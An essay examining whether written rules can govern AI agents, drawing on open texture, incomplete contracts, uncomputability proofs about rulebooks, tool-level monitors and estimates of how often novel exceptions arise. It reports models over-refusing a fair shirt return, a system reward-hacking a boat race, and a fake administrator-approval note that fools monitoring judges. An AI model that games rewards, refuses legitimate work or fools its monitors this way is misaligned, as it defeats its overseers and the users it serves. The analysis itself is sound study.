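# Can written rules govern AI agents in open environments? Novel cases, loopholes and the replies

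## What it means for an agent's rules to be incomplete

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as issuing refunds, changing bookings, editing files and sending messages. Companies mostly govern these agents with written rules. An airline gives its agent the refund policy, a software firm gives its agent a list of commands it may run, and the developer of the underlying model writes a longer document about how the model should behave in general. People disagree about whether such rules can govern agents adequately. Philosophers, lawyers, economists and computer scientists had all encountered this disagreement by the end of the 1970s, before these agents existed.

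Suppose a shirt company accepts returns only if the shirt is in its original condition. A customer asks to return a shirt that is not in its original condition because it arrived torn. The policy as written rules out the return. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) tested people and a range of language models on this case. Of the people, 72.7 percent would process the return, while the models mostly refused.

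The company's policy is a small norm base, meaning a set of explicit rules (obligations, prohibitions and permissions), in prose or code, that an agent is meant to follow. The torn shirt is an exception, meaning a case in which applying a rule as written gives a result that the rule's authors, or the people it serves, would reject. The broader term "uncovered case" includes any case for which the norm base has no rule, has contradictory rules, or gives a plainly wrong result. The policy does have a rule that applies to the torn shirt, so the case is uncovered only because the result is plainly wrong.

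How often such cases turn up depends on the setting. Missionaries and cannibals, a common puzzle in AI research, is a closed system. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals may never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. *Missionaries and Cannibals* (McCarthy, 1980) uses Saul Amarel's encoding, in which three digits give the number of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so the game runs from 331 to 000. There are at most 32 such triples (4 × 4 × 2), so someone could write a complete rulebook by marking each one as allowed or forbidden. An agent that buys things on the web works in an open environment, where nobody has fixed the participants, actions and circumstances in advance and where others may adapt to the agent. Sellers redesign their pages, new kinds of product appear, and some of the people who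 write to the agent have studied how it tends to respond.

### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the phrase "open texture" in 1945. In Shapiro and Roberts's restatement (*Open Texture and Analyticity*, 2019), a word has open texture if there could be a thing for which neither the established use of the word nor the facts about the thing settle whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead, and a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new sort of radiation. He distinguished open texture from vagueness. A vague word like "tall" can be made precise by stipulating a cutoff (Shapiro and Roberts offer 1.835 metres), but no stipulation can eliminate open texture, because nobody knows beforehand what kind of case will raise doubt.

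The gold example is less convincing now, because scientists define gold by its atomic number and many philosophers think science fixes the boundaries of words for natural kinds. Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's Open Texture*, also faults Waismann for mixing questions about what a word means with questions about what anyone can know. Neither objection is much help to someone writing a refund policy. "Original condition" and "customer" do not name natural kinds, and no future science will settle what they cover.

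The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but people can argue about whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart held that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, or nobody could communicate with it, and that a "penumbra" of debatable cases surrounds the core. He thought human invention and nature keep adding to these cases. Someone has to decide them because the rule's wording does not settle them.

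In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart (1961) argues that better drafting would not remove the penumbra. If the world had a finite number of features, and lawmakers knew every way these could combine, they could settle every case in advance. They do not know this, and their ignorance of the facts leaves their own aims unsettled too. Hart's example is an electric toy car. The people who banned vehicles had chosen quiet over the convenience of motorists, but they had never chosen between quiet and the pleasure of children, so they had no intention that would settle the case. An agent that tries to infer what a policy's writers meant can face the same problem, since the writers had no view on some cases.

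A rule can also clearly apply and still produce a result that looks absurd, and this is the more important problem for the torn shirt. Lon Fuller, another legal theorist, replied to Hart with the example of a military truck that a group of patriots wants to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. As Schauer (2008) explains, Fuller took Hart to believe that the ordinary meaning of words fixes the core of a rule, and offered the truck as a counterexample. A truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, so the rule against vehicles clearly applies, yet excluding the memorial looks absurd. Someone could argue that a shirt torn on arrival is in its original condition as far as the customer is concerned, which would move it into Hart's penumbra, but the scenario states that the shirt is not in its original condition.

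Computer scientists met the problem when they tried to write down facts about the world. In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1977) tried to state the common knowledge that a boat can carry things across a river. He found the plain statement false, because a rowboat may leak or have no oars. If he added those conditions, a critic could supply another, such as a blocked exhaust on a diesel boat. The intended claim is that the boat works unless something prevents it, but nobody can list in advance everything that might. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

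McCarthy's 1980 text illustrates this with an "inventive dunce" who, given the river puzzle, proposes to walk half a mile upstream and use a bridge. The puzzle neither mentions a bridge nor rules one out. Once the puzzler excludes bridges, the dunce proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse, and later objects to the official solution because a sea monster might swallow the boat. The 32-state version holds only if everyone accepts the convention that nothing exists beyond what the puzzle mentions or implies. McCarthy proposed a form of reasoning, circumscription, that makes this convention a logical step. A reasoner using it concludes that nothing prevents the use of the boat unless the known facts require that something does, and withdraws the conclusion if a new fact, such as a leak, comes in. He acknowledged that outside puzzles the result is only a conjecture. He also doubted that probabilities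 would help, since people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they have thought of the odd possibilities, let alone weighed them.

A permission in a norm base has much the same structure as McCarthy's boat rule. "Refund if the shirt is in its original condition" holds unless the customer stole the shirt, paid with someone else's card, or has already had the money back, and the list of exceptions has no natural end. The analogy seems to us close only in form, because the boat rule concerns whether an action will work and the refund rule concerns whether it is right. In both cases, the rule's author cannot list every exception.

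In economics, a complete contingent contract sets out what the parties owe each other in every possible state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains that such contracts are routinely impossible because people cannot think of every contingency, drafting takes time and money, and courts cannot verify some facts. Its example is a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which looks complete but doesn't cover a hurricane that wipes out the crop or peas that arrive rotten. Some gaps are deliberate. Parties leave a term open because they expect to know more later, or because a judge with better information can fill it in. The paper applies this analysis to reward functions, the numerical scores that designers train a system to maximise, and concludes that errors in them are routine and largely unavoidable. A written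 policy resembles a contract more than a reward function does, so the comparison probably fits agents under written rules at least as well.

Incomplete rules raise the question of who decides the cases they leave out. In his economics Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Oliver Hart (2017) calls the right to decide whatever a contract leaves out the residual control right. He describes a power plant that builds next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. Purity is hard to define because coal can contain many impurities. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the one that matters, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver ashy coal, which is cheaper to produce but more expensive to burn. This is a loophole, a course of action that fits the wording of the rules but defeats their purpose. The plant and the mine can at least renegotiate. With an agent, someone must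 settle beforehand whether the model, a person on call or a fixed default decides such a case.

### A verdict for every case, and the right verdict

"Complete" has two meanings here, and much of the dispute comes from switching between them. Scott and Triantis (2005), in *Incomplete Contracts and the Theory of Contract Design*, distinguish the two. Lawyers call a contract incomplete if it gives no obligation for some state of the world, while economists call it incomplete if the obligation it gives is inefficient in some state. Gaps of the first kind are easy to close. In Scott and Triantis's example, a term that obliges a seller to hand over a blue widget on a fixed date for $10,000 covers every state of the world, including those in which the widget costs more to make than it is worth to the buyer. They call such a contract "obligationally complete" and "informationally incomplete".

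Adding the clause "whatever is not permitted is forbidden" makes a norm base complete, because every action the rules did not cover now has a verdict. The opposite clause, "whatever is not forbidden is permitted", closes the gaps equally well. Software engineers call the first approach an allowlist and the second a blocklist. An allowlist can wrongly forbid acceptable actions that nobody listed, while a blocklist can wrongly permit unacceptable ones.

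Legal theorists caution that the clause closes gaps only if someone adopts it as a further norm. Rodríguez, simplifying a definition by Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, describes a normative gap as a case that the system connects to no solution. In *Lagunas, permisos y discreción*, Navarro (2013) reports Bulygin's argument that the weak version of the principle that whatever is not forbidden is permitted cannot guarantee completeness, because it is true by definition and only restates that there is no prohibition.

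Even then, the clause does not resolve a conflict between a rule that requires an action and another that forbids it, or settle whether a toy car is a vehicle. Formal completeness is still easy to achieve, because the drafter can rank the rules by priority and stipulate that the answer is no when in doubt.

None of this helps the customer with the torn shirt, because the policy already covered that case and produced a bad result. A closing clause can even produce more bad results, because it settles cases that nobody has examined. Hart made this point about judges who freeze the meaning of a rule's terms to gain certainty. He wrote that they settle future cases in advance, "but also in the dark".

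A single added sentence can give a set of rules an answer for every case. A critic who argues only that rules cannot have an answer for everything is therefore wrong, and a vendor who promises that its agent's policy covers every case has promised very little. The two sides disagree about how often the verdicts are wrong and how much harm the wrong ones do. Judging a verdict wrong also takes care, because the people who write a rule and the people it serves may want different things. More than a quarter of the people who considered the torn shirt did not choose to process the return. Where there is no agreed answer, it would be unfair to count the verdict against the norm base.

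### The argument against explicit norms

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, gives a recent statement of the case against codified rules, drawing on Hart's open texture, on adversaries who adapt and on errors that nobody can undo. Li treats these as separate properties of a task. Put together as an argument about agents, with the steps that critics tend to leave implicit, they come to something like this:

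1. Novelty does not run out. An open environment goes on producing kinds of case that the authors of the norms did not foresee.
2. Adversaries seek it. People who would gain from a wrong verdict look for the cases in which the norm base gives one.
3. More capable agents reach more of it. An agent with more tools and longer tasks gets into situations that a simpler one never would.
4. Errors there are costly, and some are irreversible.
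5. When the norms give a wrong verdict or none, nothing else stops the agent from making the error.
6. Therefore explicit norms fail.

Premise 1 is weaker than its origins in Waismann and Hart suggest. They give good reasons to think that unforeseen cases are always *possible*, but the argument works only if such cases are common enough to matter. Waismann's example of a cat that returns from the dead is too rare to count. How common unforeseen cases are is an empirical question, and the answer differs for each deployment.

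Premise 2 makes the question harder, because an adversary can turn a rare case into a frequent one by repeating it. Li relies on work in computer security, which holds that an attacker needs to succeed at only one of the points the defender must protect, and can move on to another once the defender repairs it. This seems to us the most robust premise where people can make money from the agent's mistakes, but it has little force where they can't.

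An example from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrates premise 3. OpenAI rewarded a learning system with the points in a boat-racing video game, and the system found that it could score highly by circling the targets without finishing the race. A system too weak to discover this strategy might have raced more or less as intended. But a more capable agent may also be better at working out what the people who wrote a rule wanted.

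Whether premise 4 is true depends on the job. Li's examples include a judge who publishes a sentence and a trader who executes a position. If a company wrongly refuses to take back a shirt, the customer loses the price of the shirt and the company loses some goodwill, but the company can put both right the next day. Li argues from social theory and doesn't measure how agents perform under written rules, so the paper supports the premises as possibilities but doesn't show how often they hold.

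Premise 5 usually goes unstated, and the conclusion does not follow without it. Most of the replies aim at it:

- Narrowing where the agent works attacks premise 1, on the ground that new kinds of case become rare inside a small enough operating domain, the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work.
- Detecting uncovered cases attacks premise 5, because a warning can come between a bad verdict and the action.
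- Referring those cases to people, or escalation, attacks premise 5 as well, by handing the decision to someone who can see what the authors of the rule could not.
- Defaulting to caution attacks premise 4, on the theory that an agent which refuses, stops or waits when no rule decides will mostly make cheap mistakes.
- Training judgment attacks premise 5 from inside the agent, which learns when not to apply a rule as written, an approach that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models also favours.

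These replies depend on one another. Detection is useful only if a person or a default then takes over, and neither can take over a case that nobody has noticed. A detector that looks only for cases the rules don't address would miss the torn shirt. None of the replies refutes premise 2. An adversary who can no longer exploit the rule may instead invent a sad story for an agent trained to make exceptions, or send so many odd cases that the people on call stop reading them.

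### Giving up norms, or adding to them

The conclusion that explicit norms "fail" could mean that developers should abandon them and govern agents by some other means, or only that norms need to be supplemented. The premises support the weaker reading, at least for open environments with real stakes. The stronger reading also requires showing that the replacement does better overall when the ordinary cases that norms already get right are counted too, and an argument about unforeseen cases cannot show this.

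Hart encountered the strong reading in law, where it was known as rule-scepticism. He described the sceptic as sometimes a disappointed absolutist, who finds that rules are not what they would be in a world of perfect foresight and concludes that there are no rules. Hart replied, "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule", and gave the example of a promise to visit a friend. If someone falls dangerously ill and needs care, that is reason enough to break the promise. Nobody can list all such reasons beforehand, but this does not mean that promises never bind.

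Hart thought rules work well where one easily recognised feature of a situation nearly always outweighs the rest. His crude example is killing, where the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few enough for a drafter to name. Where the relevant features vary too much from case to case, legislatures use standards such as "reasonable care" and leave someone to weigh those features each time. Most norm bases for agents contain both kinds of norm. A rule that an agent must never send a customer's card number to a stranger resembles the prohibition on killing, while an instruction to treat complaints fairly resembles "reasonable care". Hart also thought that cases are harder to foresee in some fields of conduct than in others, so a norm base that is good enough for handling shirt returns may be far from good enough for trading shares.

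## What has been proved about complete rulebooks

A company must first decide what kind of completeness it wants from its rulebook. A closing clause can easily give a verdict for every case, but no drafter can promise that every verdict will be right. Between these, a company could ask that software be able to prove, before the agent runs a program, that the program will keep the rules. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that this is not possible for all programs. The proof sets aside the difficulties that occupied Hart and McCarthy by assuming that the rules are precise, that neither the rules nor the agent's tools ever change, and that every program either complies or does not.

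### Why no rulebook clears every safe program

In Pérez-Acle's setting, an AI assistant writes a program, called a plan, and a gatekeeper decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper can read the code and test it with no time limit. It has a permissive rulebook, which describes programs to allow, and a prohibitive one, which describes programs to refuse. Each rulebook is finite but may cover infinitely many programs. Every verdict needs a certificate, meaning a finite piece of evidence that a mechanical procedure can check in finite time. Suppose a rule forbids opening a certain safe. If a program opens it at step 500, the number 500 is a certificate of the violation, because anyone can run the program for 500 steps and check whether the safe opens. The search for a certificate may go on forever, as long as checking one takes finite time.

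A rulebook is sound if it never certifies a program wrongly, and exact if it also certifies every program it should. With two exact rulebooks, one for each verdict, the gatekeeper could always reach a verdict by searching both at once, because it would eventually find a certificate in one or the other.

The obstacle is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If a program stops, running it long enough will show this, but no method can identify every program that runs forever. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M and opens the safe if M stops. The new program is safe exactly when M never stops. A rulebook that certified every safe program could therefore be used to identify every program that never stops, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues used the same construction in 2021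 to argue that nobody could reliably contain a superintelligent system, so this part of the result is not new.

Pérez-Acle's worked example uses Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (10 is 3 + 7). The program checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it finds a number that is not such a sum. It is short and easy to read, but proving that it never opens the safe would mean proving the conjecture, which nobody has done. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so no feasible test run will show the program opening the safe. In runs of up to a million steps, Pérez-Acle's test permitted the program every time. The same test caught a control program, built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, at step 1,001.

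A proof can change the status of such a program. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called an event of enormous historic significance. Mathematicians have known for decades how to restate the hypothesis as the claim that a certain numerical search never finds anything. A program that opens the safe only if that search succeeds therefore has a certificate. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, puts the proof at around 17 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The theorem rules out a single rulebook that covers every safe program, but it doesn't rule out certifying any particular one.

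A certificate also covers only the formal statement as written. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) includes a deliberately wrong Lean version of Goldbach's conjecture, in which the primes 3 and 3 count as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. The proof of this version passed all six automatic checks. Someone who translates "do not disclose customer data" into code could make a similar mistake by accident and get valid certificates for the wrong rule.

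Pérez-Acle applies the analysis to three norms. Safety means that a program never performs a forbidden operation. Confidentiality means that it publishes the same output whichever of two values a secret has. Response means that it eventually answers every request. The table shows, for each norm, whether certificates could cover every violation and every case of compliance.

| Norm | Every violation? | Every case of compliance? |
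|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes. The forbidden act appears in the record. | No. The next step may be the forbidden one. |
| Confidentiality | No. An output that seems to have stopped short may only be slow. | No. Outputs that match so far may differ later. |
| Response | No. An unanswered request may still get an answer. | No. The next request may go unanswered. |

The least obvious entry is that some leaks cannot be confirmed. Suppose a program publishes a 0 if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it first runs M and publishes a 0 only if M stops. If M never stops, an observer who sees no output could in principle infer that the secret is 1, but confirming this leak would require confirming that M runs forever.

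More generally, Pérez-Acle shows that certificates can cover a whole category of visible behaviour exactly when some finite record of events settles each case and nothing the program does later can undo it. Anyone writing a norm base can therefore look for rules of this form, such as "publish a signed statement before acting", where a short record can establish compliance for good. Some prohibitions can be reworded this way, but "never send a card number to a stranger" has no obvious equivalent.

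Adding rules to a rulebook does not make it complete. For any sound permissive rulebook, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and opens the safe if it finds one. Opening the safe is a violation, so a sound rulebook cannot certify this program. The search therefore never ends, the safe stays shut, and the rulebook has left out a safe program. The program consists of the rulebook's checking procedure and some extra code, which stays about the same length however long the procedure is (938 to 949 characters in the four cases that Pérez-Acle built). Adding a rule to cover this program creates a new rulebook, which leaves out another program.

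The omitted program is harmless, however. A sound permissive rulebook errs by not clearing good programs, so a company that relies on one loses useful work. Li's argument against codified norms is mainly about the opposite error, in which the rules let an agent do damage, so the theorem supports that argument less than its title may suggest.

### Time limits and partial lists

Most real systems stop a program that runs too long, and a time limit makes all three norms decidable. To learn whether a program opens the safe within an hour, the gatekeeper can run it for an hour in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment where its actions have no outside effect. For the response norm, the gatekeeper must also limit the number of requests it tests. This test covers only the first hour, so a program that passes may open the safe a minute later if someone lets it continue.

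In the worst case, no checker that is always right can be much faster than running the program for the full time. For any checker, Pérez-Acle writes a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict, opening the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and staying idle otherwise. Any verdict that arrives well before the deadline is therefore wrong. In a simulation with eight checkers and eight time limits, the checker that ran each program for the full time was right on every one of these programs. The seven faster checkers were wrong on all of them, including one that ran programs for half the time and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction.

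Real computers are finite, so a checker could in principle follow every program until it repeats a state. This would take too long in practice, because a program with only 100 bits of memory has 2^100 possible states, about 10^30, and can take that many steps before it repeats one. A faster checker must sometimes err or decline to answer.

Pérez-Acle's positive result relies on the fact that declining to answer is often acceptable. The result distinguishes programs that a gatekeeper must admit from safe programs that it may admit but need not. A gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can meet these requirements exactly when a machine can decide membership in some list that contains every program the gatekeeper must admit and no forbidden ones. The list may include any of the other safe programs. Such a list exists if the gatekeeper must admit only programs of one simple, recognisable form,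 but not if it must admit every safe program.

Such a list is an allowlist backed by a proof, and engineers already use them. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has a verifier that admits small add-on programs only if it can prove them safe. How many safe programs a list rejects depends on how crude it is. Pérez-Acle enumerated every program model with three, four and five states and admitted only those with no forbidden operation anywhere in them. This list never admitted an unsafe model, but the share of safe models it admitted fell from 71.9 percent at three states to 47.3 percent at five. A more precise list would admit more of the safe models, since models this small can be classified exactly.

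To estimate how often ordinary programs would cause trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Each test permitted any program that did nothing forbidden within a fixed number of steps. Only 1.6 percent of the programs were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs of 24 instructions, an 8-step test wrongly permitted 30.2 percent, a 16-step test 2.9 percent and a 32-step test 0.2 percent. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length.

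Running the confidentiality test for longer did not stop it from wrongly rejecting between 0.03 and 0.37 percent of compliant programs, depending on program length. The rejected programs publish the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one output is ahead of the other whenever the test stops.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones. That seems right for the programs tested, but random instructions are a poor stand-in for code that a language model writes to do a job. The error counts also exclude programs whose true status Pérez-Acle could not establish, which may remove some of the hardest ones. We put more weight on the adversarial half of the conclusion because it rests on a proof. To exploit the obstruction, though, an attacker would have to know how the checker works and get the agent to submit the adversarial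 program.

### Checking each action as it comes

Many agents call tools one at a time rather than submitting a whole program for approval. A company can put a software check in front of each call that rejects forbidden calls whatever the agent decides. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual cycle. The monitor holds the call, works out the state it would produce, then either lets it through or blocks it and returns an explanation so the agent can try something else.

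This avoids the halting problem for plain prohibitions. No general method can determine in advance whether a program that runs M and then opens the safe will ever reach the second step. A tool-level check only has to refuse the call that opens the safe, so it doesn't need to determine whether M stops.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which policies such a check can enforce without ever letting a violation through or interfering with a sequence of actions that complies. A policy can be enforced this way if and only if every violation shows up at some definite point in the record and the check can recognise a record with no violation so far. For an assistant that handles email and payments, Ray's examples of enforceable policies are a daily cap on transfers to each recipient and a rule against sending anything after the user has withdrawn access.

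The rule "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" does not qualify. The check cannot reverse a payment after it has gone out, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have sent the confirmation. An airline's rule that its agent must rebook every passenger whose flight it cancels has the same form. The airline could set a deadline, but a check that detects a missed deadline still cannot make the agent act.

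The restriction to prohibitions of this kind goes back to Fred Schneider's 2000 work on security monitors. *VIGIL* (2026), a monitor for agent skills, works within it. It checks policies about the whole sequence of events so far. Because the recorded sequence is finite, the monitor can turn each decision into one query for an automatic solver.

The language that rules are written in also affects what can be checked about them. Someone writing rules may want to know whether they can ever block anything, since a rule that never does is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no procedure can answer this for every rule set in a language with two counters that rules can raise, lower and test for zero. A procedure can always answer it in a narrower language, where counters only go up and rules compare them with fixed numbers. The narrower language still covers spending caps, quotas and withdrawn access,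 so most companies would lose little by using it.

All this assumes that the check has the relevant facts. Ray's assistant also has a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients, and a fallible judge, typically another language model, must decide whether a message contains personal information. Ray ran an agent through 949 test episodes containing planted attacks, with and without such a judge in front of its tools. A strict judge cut successful attacks from 4.7 percent of episodes to 0.4 percent, but it blocked 78 percent of calls, and the agent's task success rate fell from 25.4 to 18.0 percent. A more lenient judge blocked 12 percent of calls and had no statistically clear effect on attacks. In a separate test, a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the request raised the miss rate of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points.

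### From the theorem to a deployed agent

Pérez-Acle offers three questions for deciding whether the theorem applies to a system. Does the agent submit code in a fully general language, with no limit on running time? Do the norms concern what the code visibly does? Must a machine be able to check the evidence behind every verdict? For an airline's refund agent, the answer to the first question is no, because the agent makes a handful of calls to fixed tools. A coding agent comes closer, but its operator normally sets a time limit, so the relevant result is the one about time limits.

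The results concern the worst case, and Pérez-Acle says explicitly that they do not give a probability of harm or show that deployed agents fail. They are also not evidence against short norms. The four-word rule "Never open the safe" specifies exactly which programs are safe, but no procedure can identify all of them in advance. A buyer can reasonably ask a vendor for tool-level checks on the most important prohibitions, and for a list of programs proved safe where the agent runs its own code. No vendor can verify in advance every safe program the agent might write.

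The theorem has no bearing on open texture, because its forbidden operation is a specified event that every program clearly either performs or doesn't. Words such as "reasonable" and "original condition" have no such clear boundary. The theorem also takes the norm as given, so it cannot show that a norm is bad. For example, a checker could instantly certify that refusing to take back the torn shirt complies with the company's policy, even if the policy is a bad one.

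## Estimating how often the rules will meet something new

An airline can use its own records to estimate how many of tomorrow's passengers its refund policy will fail, at least for passengers who are not trying to defeat the policy. A proof about worst cases cannot provide that number. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on the problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. They estimated what statisticians call the missing mass, which is the probability that the next case is of a kind that has not appeared before.

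### The Good–Turing estimate

Take a log of n cases and sort them into kinds. Pull one case out at random and check whether any other case in the log is of the same kind. There is no match exactly when the case is the only one of its kind, so the chance of finding no match is the number of kinds that appear once divided by n. The next case to arrive is in nearly the same position as the one pulled out, provided it comes from the same source as the rest. This gives the Good–Turing estimate:

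missing mass ≈ (kinds that appear exactly once) ÷ (cases in the log)

Suppose each case is an independent draw and kind j has probability p_j. The probability that kind j is absent from the first n cases and appears in the next is p_j(1 − p_j)^n. Summing this over all kinds gives the expected missing mass. In a log of n + 1 cases, kind j appears exactly once with probability (n + 1)p_j(1 − p_j)^n, because its one appearance can come at any of n + 1 places. The expected number of kinds that appear once in n + 1 cases is therefore exactly n + 1 times the expected missing mass after n cases. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, credit this identity to Good and Turing. The estimate uses the actual count instead of the expected one, and n instead of n + 1, so it doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist.

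*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.62/n, so with 100,000 cases the typical error is at most a quarter of a percentage point. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that Good–Turing comes very close to the best possible rate of convergence where the tail is heavy, so a better formula would not help much there. Sorting the cases carefully probably matters more.

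### Counting exceptions instead of situations

A norm base can cover situations that its writers did not anticipate. When a customer returns the first lilac shirt the company has ever sold, the rule about original condition still applies. An estimate based on all situations would therefore greatly overstate how often the rules fail. Reviewers should put every case that the rules handled acceptably into one group and sort only the exceptions into kinds. Cases that no rule covers, or on which the rules conflict, can be counted among the exceptions.

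A hypothetical airline's agent handles 100,000 cases a day. In one day's log, reviewers find 1,000 kinds of exception that appear exactly once. Dividing 1,000 by 100,000 gives an estimate that 1 percent of the next day's cases, or about 1,000, will be exceptions of kinds that the first day's log does not contain.

Even this estimate assumes that the airline amends its rules overnight for every exception it has already seen. If it doesn't, the rules will also fail to cover old exceptions when they recur, and the uncovered share will be higher than 1 percent. An airline that can review only 5,000 cases can use the same formula, but the result will then estimate the share of cases involving exceptions that don't appear in those 5,000.

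The calculation needs no special software, but *SpeciAL4PM* (Kabierski, Imenkamp and colleagues, 2024) presents a free program for it. The program uses methods for counting biological species to report the coverage of a log of office work, which is one minus the missing mass. The user chooses what counts as a kind.

### How quickly new kinds run out

Defenders of written rules correctly reply that the missing mass shrinks with experience, but how fast it shrinks varies greatly. In many collections, including the words of a language, the number of distinct kinds seen in n observations grows roughly as n to the power *a*, where *a* lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for heavier tails. Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that in such collections the number of kinds seen only once grows at the same rate, so the missing mass falls as n to the power (*a* − 1). To cut it tenfold, an operator needs 10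 to the power 1/(1 − *a*) times as much data, which is 100 times as much at *a* = 0.5 and 100,000 times as much at *a* = 0.8.

Dividing the number of kinds that appear once in the log by the number of distinct kinds also gives an estimate of *a*. The table applies this to the airline. Every row starts with the same 1,000 kinds that appear once, and so with the same 1 percent.

| *a* | Exception kinds in the first day's log | Length of log needed to reach 0.1 percent | New exceptions per day after a year |
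|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5,000 | 18 days | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 100 days | 52 |
| 0.8 | 1,250 | 100,000 days (274 years) | 307 |

The log with the fewest kinds has the heaviest tail. Four in five of its kinds have appeared only once, which suggests that many others have yet to appear.

The prospects are much better if there are finitely many kinds, all equally likely, because the missing mass falls exponentially. Suppose the airline faces 2,700 kinds of exception, each arising about once a day. The first day's log would again contain about 1,000 kinds that appear once. Each further day would divide the missing mass by about 2.7, and after a week the airline would see only two or three new exceptions a day.

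An operator can't distinguish this case from a heavy tail using one day's log. The share of kinds that appear once would be 0.58 after the first day, which looks like a power law between the last two rows of the table. After the second day, the share would drop to 0.31, whereas under a power law it would stay about the same. The operator should therefore track this share as the log grows before relying on any forecast.

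The next day's log also provides a direct test. For *a* = 0.5, a formula from Ben-Hamou and colleagues predicts about 830 new kinds on the second day. This is fewer than the 1,000 new exceptions because some new kinds occur more than once.

The number of incidents can rise even as their rate falls. If the airline grows tenfold, its log also grows tenfold and the missing mass falls, but it applies to ten times as many cases. After the same number of days, the larger airline would face about three times as many new exceptions per day at *a* = 0.5, and about six times as many at *a* = 0.8.

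### The argument from driverless cars

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, has made the best-known argument of this kind. Developers of these cars long relied on driving until something failed, fixing it and driving on. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that this cycle may never make the cars acceptably safe if surprises follow a heavy-tailed distribution. His *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that finding enough of the unknown hazards may cost more than any company can afford, even when all the evidence about known hazards looks good.

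Many of the surprises are new combinations of ordinary things. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign. If someone is resting a hand on a fixed sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. But if a construction worker is holding a sign on a loose pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent training set contains all three objects but may not contain both arrangements.

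The essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* generalises the point, arguing that repeated fixes will never bring the failure rate close to zero. The number of unusual cases grows exponentially with the number of ways in which situations can differ, and fixing one case does nothing for the others. Twenty yes-or-no features already give more than a million combinations. But a rule that depends on one feature, such as a limit on refunds, settles half a million of them at once, whatever the other nineteen features are. The argument has force only where the right answer depends on the combination, as it does with the stop sign. "Never" is also too strong, since even at *a* = 0.8 the missing mass falls towards zero, although the airline would have to wait 274 years for a tenfold improvement.

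The analogy with written rules is imperfect because Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in a car's training data, and holds that any mistake not due to faulty equipment involves one by definition. A count of edge cases therefore measures the weakness of the software as well as the variety of the world. His earlier post, *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), suits a norm base better because it separates ordinary defects, where the designers knew what the system should do but failed to build it, from surprises, where something was missing from the requirements. The estimate should exclude defects, such as the airline's agent misreading a date, and count only surprises, such as a policy with no clause for passengers stranded by a closed airspace.

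### What office records show

There is little public data on how often written rules fail in ordinary office work. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues cite work by Dijkman and others that describes exceptions not foreseen at the design stage as "surprisingly frequent", but that phrase doesn't give a rate.

Records of business processes at least show how much the variety of cases can differ within one company. Gutermuth, Lahann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Compliant Purchase Order Handling*, analysed 251,734 purchase-order items from a multinational maker of paints and coatings. The log contains only 42 kinds of step, such as recording an invoice or cancelling a receipt, but these occur in 11,973 different sequences. The 15,182 items that could be invoiced only after delivery followed 4,228 different sequences, while the 14,498 items of consignment goods, which the company bills in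 a separate process, followed 281.

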